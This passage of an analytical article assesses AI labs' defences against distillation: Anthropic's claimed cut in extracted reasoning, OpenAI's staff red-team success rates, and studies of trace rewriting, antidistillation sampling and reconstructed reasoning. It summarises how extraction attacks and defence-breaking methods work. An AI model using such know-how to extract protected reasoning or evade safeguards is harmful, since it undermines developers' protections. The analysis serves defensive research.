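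Anthropic recognises this risk, so it urged other developers to build their own defences. Its main objection to distillation is that the practice spreads dangerous capabilities without safeguards, so total extraction matters more to that argument than extraction from Claude.

There is no good public evidence of how many distillers have left. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted shows that at least one group was seeking a competitor's hidden reasoning in the same year, but it began about two months before preserved thinking, so preserved thinking can't have caused it. The campaign began a few weeks after Anthropic strengthened its classifiers in June, which is compatible with displacement but just as compatible with a laboratory wanting data from several models at once, as Zhipu did.

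Distillers could also keep using Claude but collect something else. Anthropic says the Chinese company Xiaomi replayed its own users' sessions through Claude. Claude rebuilt the software environments those users had worked in, wrote both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of answers. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April. Those uses don't require access to Claude's hidden reasoning, so a complete switch to them would count as a success in the 90 to 99 percent figure. In February, Anthropic also reported that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts.

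Interconnects argued that the numbers of exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February were "just scratching the surface" of the synthetic data that people generate through American companies' APIs. Synthetic data is text that a model writes and a developer uses for training. The remark suggests that a laboratory shut out of Claude's reasoning would have many other sources to draw on, but it doesn't estimate how much distillation Anthropic missed, because much of the synthetic data is presumably legitimate.

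### The attack that hasn't happened yet

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the full set of new measures. Extraction may therefore have fallen because the defences are strong, or because the most capable distillers hadn't yet put much effort into defeating them.

The admission leaves open whether such an attempt has taken place, because Anthropic knows only about the attempts it has noticed, and a sophisticated distiller would try hard to avoid notice. A campaign that succeeded undetected would not change the measured figure.

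It is at least as plausible that distillers were still preparing. The newest measure was less than three weeks old, and a laboratory with Alibaba's resources could repeat the 12,000-request experiment against the new safeguards. If it found a reliable method, extraction could recover quickly, and Anthropic's count might not show the recovery immediately.

### How OpenAI's test compares

OpenAI avoided the problem of undetected extraction by measuring how often its own staff succeeded in attacking its models. The staff knew about every attempt and every success, so U was zero in both tests. The fall in the success rate from 54.0 to 0.2 percent therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's ability to recognise a distiller.

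The test has a different weakness, which is that an average success rate can hide the technique that works best, the one a distiller would want. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the percentages as averages across OpenAI's internal tests. If OpenAI had tried 50 techniques (an invented number) equally often, and one worked 10 percent of the time while the others never worked, the average would be 0.2 percent. A distiller who found the working technique would succeed 50 times as often as that average. The test also covers only techniques that OpenAI's staff thought of, so it too can miss extraction.

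OpenAI's post treats resistance to extraction and the detection of campaigns as separate measures of progress, which is sensible. The percentages cover only resistance.

Anthropic says Google published a threat tracker on adversarial distillation earlier in 2026, but Google doesn't seem to have released a before-and-after percentage. No outside organisation appears to have checked Anthropic's figure, which would require at least a sample of Anthropic's records.

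### Estimating what Anthropic misses

Anthropic could estimate the undetected share with a version of OpenAI's test. Its staff could extract reasoning from Claude through accounts that the detection team doesn't know about, then check how many of those tokens the team counted. If the team found only half, Anthropic would have reason to double its count of 5 million tokens to 10 million. It would need a separate estimate for the "before" period, ideally by running the detector over staff attacks from that time.

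Another way to estimate how many campaigns go undetected is to compare two detection methods. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many in a second sample are marked. Suppose one method looks for suspicious text and finds 80 campaigns, while another looks for coordinated accounts and finds 50, of which 40 are also among the 80. The first method therefore found 80 percent of the campaigns that the second did. If it found the same share of all campaigns, the total is probably about 100. Together the methods found 90, so both missed about 10.

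The estimate would be too low if both methods tended to miss the same campaigns, and a careful distiller would try to look normal to both. Reports from other companies would help because they rely on different records. If another company noticed a campaign using Claude that Anthropic had missed, that would be direct evidence of undetected extraction.

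## Does extracting less reasoning make the copied model weaker?

Anthropic counts reasoning tokens because it says distillers want them most. Distillers want them only to train a better student model. How much weaker the student is when they extract fewer tokens depends on how much better full reasoning is as training data than the text they can still get, and on how quickly extra reasoning stops improving the student.

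### Anthropic's test of full and summarised reasoning

Anthropic tested the value of full reasoning with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its code changes pass the project's tests. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent, a difference of 43 problems.

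The comparison is well chosen, because a distiller who can't extract any hidden reasoning can still train on the summaries.

许 doesn't report what the student scored before this training. Without that number, the two scores don't tell us how much of the benefit survives when a distiller has only summaries:

benefit kept = (score with summaries − starting score) ÷ (score with full reasoning − starting score)

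| Starting score (invented) | Gain from full reasoning | Gain from summaries | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

Hiding the reasoning would be a modest obstacle if the student started at 40 percent, but it would remove most of what the distiller hoped to gain if the student started at 70 percent.

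The amount of training data is also not given. A summary is much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so if both students saw the same number of examples, the one trained on full reasoning saw far more text. Some of the 8.6-point gap could then come from that extra text. Anthropic could check this by giving the summary student more examples until both had trained on the same amount of text.

许's account also omits the number of training runs. If each student took the test once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to which problems were chosen. But two students trained on the same data can also score differently, for example because they saw the examples in a different order. A single run of each wouldn't show how large that variation is.

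Even with these details, the test would compare two kinds of text rather than two amounts. A distiller who still gets a tenth of the full reasoning can combine it with summaries of the rest, and a student trained on both would presumably score between 71.8 and 80.4 percent.

### OpenAI's version of the experiment

OpenAI ran a similar experiment, and more of its design is available. According to 日本時事新聞, the teacher was a model roughly at GPT-6 Astra's level, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users can see and another on the full reasoning, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning.

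OpenAI tested both student models on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, and varied how many tokens the models could use while working. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

| Test | Stage and token limit | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, highest limit | 13.9% | 20.3% |
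| ExploitBench | After, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, highest limit | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full reasoning did better than the one trained on summaries whenever they had plenty of tokens to work with. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, probably because a student that learns from long reasoning also writes long reasoning and runs out of space. Similarly, in *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), students that learned from full reasoning hit the length limit on up to 15.4 percent of questions, while mid-sized students that learned from shortened reasoning did so on 1 percent or fewer.

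A serious laboratory would probably continue training a distilled model with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that this further training can erase differences between small distilled models. In OpenAI's experiment, the differences remained after reinforcement learning. At the highest token limit, the gap shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, so the gap might disappear under the much heavier training that a large laboratory could run.

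OpenAI concluded that training a student model on large amounts of full reasoning, even from permitted tasks, can teach it skills that extend beyond those tasks. It plans to repeat the experiment with other student models and training methods.

### The same reasoning in different words

Academic researchers have also altered a teacher model's reasoning to see how much weaker the student model becomes. They found that two passages of similar length can differ greatly in value as training data.

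In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's reasoning harder for other models to learn from while keeping it readable for people. They removed filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that led to it. They then trained student models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on either the original or the altered reasoning.

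On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17 percent after training on the original reasoning and 46.88 percent after training on the altered version. That is a relative drop of 13.5 percent, or about two questions.

The alterations were light. Using a fairly loose test of similarity, Ding and colleagues could match 91 percent of the original passages to the altered text, compared with 18 percent for summaries. They give two reasons why the student still performed worse. Training changes a model most at the words to which it assigns the lowest probability, and the student gave "Hmm" and "Wait" low probability, so removing them changed what it learned. Putting conclusions first also makes the student state a result before working it out, which language models do badly.

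Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had another language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that the answer stayed correct but the reasoning became less useful for training a student model. The largest drop in student accuracy was 61.3 percent, and typical drops were smaller. The teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning.

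If Anthropic used a defence like this, distillers could extract as many tokens as before and still train a worse student model, so counting extracted tokens would understate the protection.

Results like these depend on what the researchers assume a distiller will do. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words to make its text less useful for training. In earlier tests, the distiller asked each question once and trained on the unedited replies. Using the same 5,231 mathematics questions, Libon and colleagues found that deleting repetitive passages before training made the student significantly more accurate than the original test had suggested.

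They conclude that nobody can call such a defence effective without specifying how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the API it can use. They didn't test Anthropic's October safeguards, but the same caution applies to the SWE-bench scores, because a determined laboratory might get more out of summaries than Anthropic's student model did.

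### Reconstructed reasoning

A distiller who has Claude's answers but not its reasoning could have another model write plausible reasoning for them. Anthropic said in its February post that Moonshot had already tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's reasoning.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared real and reconstructed reasoning directly. It trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter student model on the same 5,000 examples, with the same answers from Claude Fable 5. One copy also trained on Fable 5's own reasoning, and the other on reasoning that a model from the student's family had written to fit those answers. Both copies then took two tests of short programming problems.

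| Reasoning in the training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's own | 64.63% | 52.38% |
| Reconstructed | 68.29% | 59.52% |

The reconstruction came out ahead by 3.7 and 7.1 points. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style.

The evidence is too thin to show that distillers can generally do at least as well with Claude's answers as with its reasoning. If they could, hiding the reasoning would achieve little. Wang trained each student only once, and the scores moved a lot during training. The student with Fable 5's own reasoning scored 66 percent on HumanEval+ at one checkpoint, ten points ahead of the student with reconstructed reasoning, then 34 percent at a later checkpoint and 65 percent at the end. The MBPP+ result is firmer, because the student with reconstructed reasoning led at every checkpoint. Wang also offers reconstructed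 reasoning through a data service, and so has an interest in the result.

Reconstruction can also fail badly. When Wang used a different reconstruction method with answers from an OpenAI model, the student scored 3.66 percent on HumanEval+ and 6.61 percent on MBPP+. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Lee and colleagues in which reasoning written backwards from a known answer made distillation worse, even though the answer was correct.

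Reconstructed reasoning is therefore a possible but unreliable substitute for extracted reasoning. SWE-bench problems also require a model to navigate a large project, and short programming exercises provide little evidence about whether reconstructed reasoning would teach that.

### Does 90 percent less reasoning mean 90 percent less benefit?

Extracting less reasoning probably doesn't make the copied model weaker, although no experiment has measured this for Claude. The closest experiment is by Griot and colleagues, who collected about 283,000 correct solutions from a large teacher model and had two other models shorten the reasoning. They trained student models on the full reasoning, the shortened reasoning or the answers alone, then tested them on mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge.

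The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter student trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The last column shows how much of the benefit from reasoning remained, using the student trained only on answers as the baseline.

| Training data | Average length of reasoning | Accuracy | Extra benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Shortened | 14.2% | 83.0% | 60% |
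| Shortened further | 8.6% | 81.5% | 42% |
| Answers only | 0 | 78.1% | 0 |

Cutting the reasoning by about 91 percent removed 58 percent of the extra benefit it gave. Full reasoning was still the best training data in every comparison Griot and colleagues made.

These percentages depend on the starting point. When Griot and colleagues adjusted all of the same student's parameters, training on answers alone became unstable. Accuracy fell to 55.0 percent, and the student almost always wrote until it reached the length limit. Relative to that much lower starting point, the two shortened versions kept 90 and 84 percent of the benefit.

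The experiment also tested shorter reasoning, which is different from having reasoning for fewer questions. Every question still came with a complete explanation, written by a model that had seen the full reasoning. After a 90 percent drop in extraction, a distiller might have full reasoning for one question in ten and none for the others.

Small sets of examples can still be useful. The s1 project of January 2025 used only 1,000 examples to train a reasoning model. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which tens of thousands were enough to give a student model reasoning ability comparable to its teacher's. Small sets may be enough because the student already has most of the necessary knowledge, and the examples mainly teach it to work through a problem before answering. It may need few examples to learn that, after which each further one adds less.

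Suppose a student model scores 40 percent before distillation and 65 percent after training on a billion tokens of Claude's reasoning. Suppose also that, within this range, each tenfold reduction in tokens lowers its score by 5 points.

| Tokens extracted | Student's score | Gain from distillation | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 65% | 25 points | 0 |
| 100 million (90% less) | 60% | 20 points | 20% |
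| 10 million (99% less) | 55% | 15 points | 40% |

In this example, even a 99 percent cut leaves more than half of the gain. But for skills that need a lot of data, a smaller cut could remove the whole gain. If a student needed 200 million tokens before it could manage programming tasks that take hours, a 90 percent cut that left the distiller with 100 million would leave it with no gain on those tasks.

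The effect also depends on which examples the distiller collects. A distiller who expects few successes can concentrate on the questions that are hardest for its student model, which would make the remaining tokens more useful on average than those collected before the drop. But if the safeguards work best on Claude's newest models, much of what gets through will come from older models and be less useful.

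The size of the original harvest also makes a large difference. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3 on example answers had 20 billion tokens.

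A tenth of Lambert's estimate would be 15 to 40 billion tokens, about the size of the whole Olmo dataset or larger. A hundredth would be 1.5 to 4 billion. His estimate covers all the text in the exchanges, not just extracted reasoning, but even a small share of an industrial-scale harvest can be a lot of training data by the standards of an open research project. Lambert also thought the Olmo dataset could reasonably be made ten times larger, which suggests that a well-equipped laboratory could use far more than these amounts.

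### How much does distillation help rival laboratories?

Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire advanced capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. Lambert agreed that Anthropic had good reason to be concerned but didn't think distillation was crucial to what Chinese labs achieve after a model's initial training.

In his view, the benefit varies greatly by capability. A laboratory without a good training process for a skill can improve very quickly by collecting data from the best model in that area. In February, he considered Claude an especially valuable source of training data for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using software tools. He expected this advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. Claude was already less distinctive in mathematics, which a distiller could learn from many models.

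Lambert said the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. A model with little training in reasoning can improve a lot from a few good examples, as s1 did with 1,000, but a leading laboratory's model has already learned most of what those examples teach. The small amount of data still extracted is therefore probably most useful to weaker developers, or to a strong laboratory that lacks one particular skill.

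He also pointed out that collecting Claude's outputs is easier than using them. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, and working out why is a research problem. The most advanced models also need large-scale reinforcement learning. Another model's outputs can't replace the student's own attempts in that training, so the laboratory still needs a lot of computing power.

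The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because distillation could save a laboratory months of work on agentic coding and still explain only a small part of its model's overall performance. Anthropic's SWE-bench result supports the idea that Claude's reasoning is useful for coding, where Lambert also expected a large benefit. The result doesn't measure how much longer a rival would need to reach the same score without Claude.

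Chinese models released since October also can't show whether extracting less reasoning makes a copied model weaker. Training takes time, so a model that came out in November may have learned from reasoning that its developer extracted in the summer.

A strong result could also mean that the laboratory had found a way around the safeguards, turned to another company's model, or improved its own reinforcement learning. A weak result could come from a shortage of chips or a failed training run. Lambert also believes that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are.

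A controlled experiment would be much more informative. Anthropic could train three copies of the same student model, one on all the reasoning that distillers used to extract, one on a tenth of it and one on a hundredth. It could give every copy the answers and summaries that remain available, then the same reinforcement learning, and repeat the process several times to see how much of the benefit a 90 or 99 percent cut removes.
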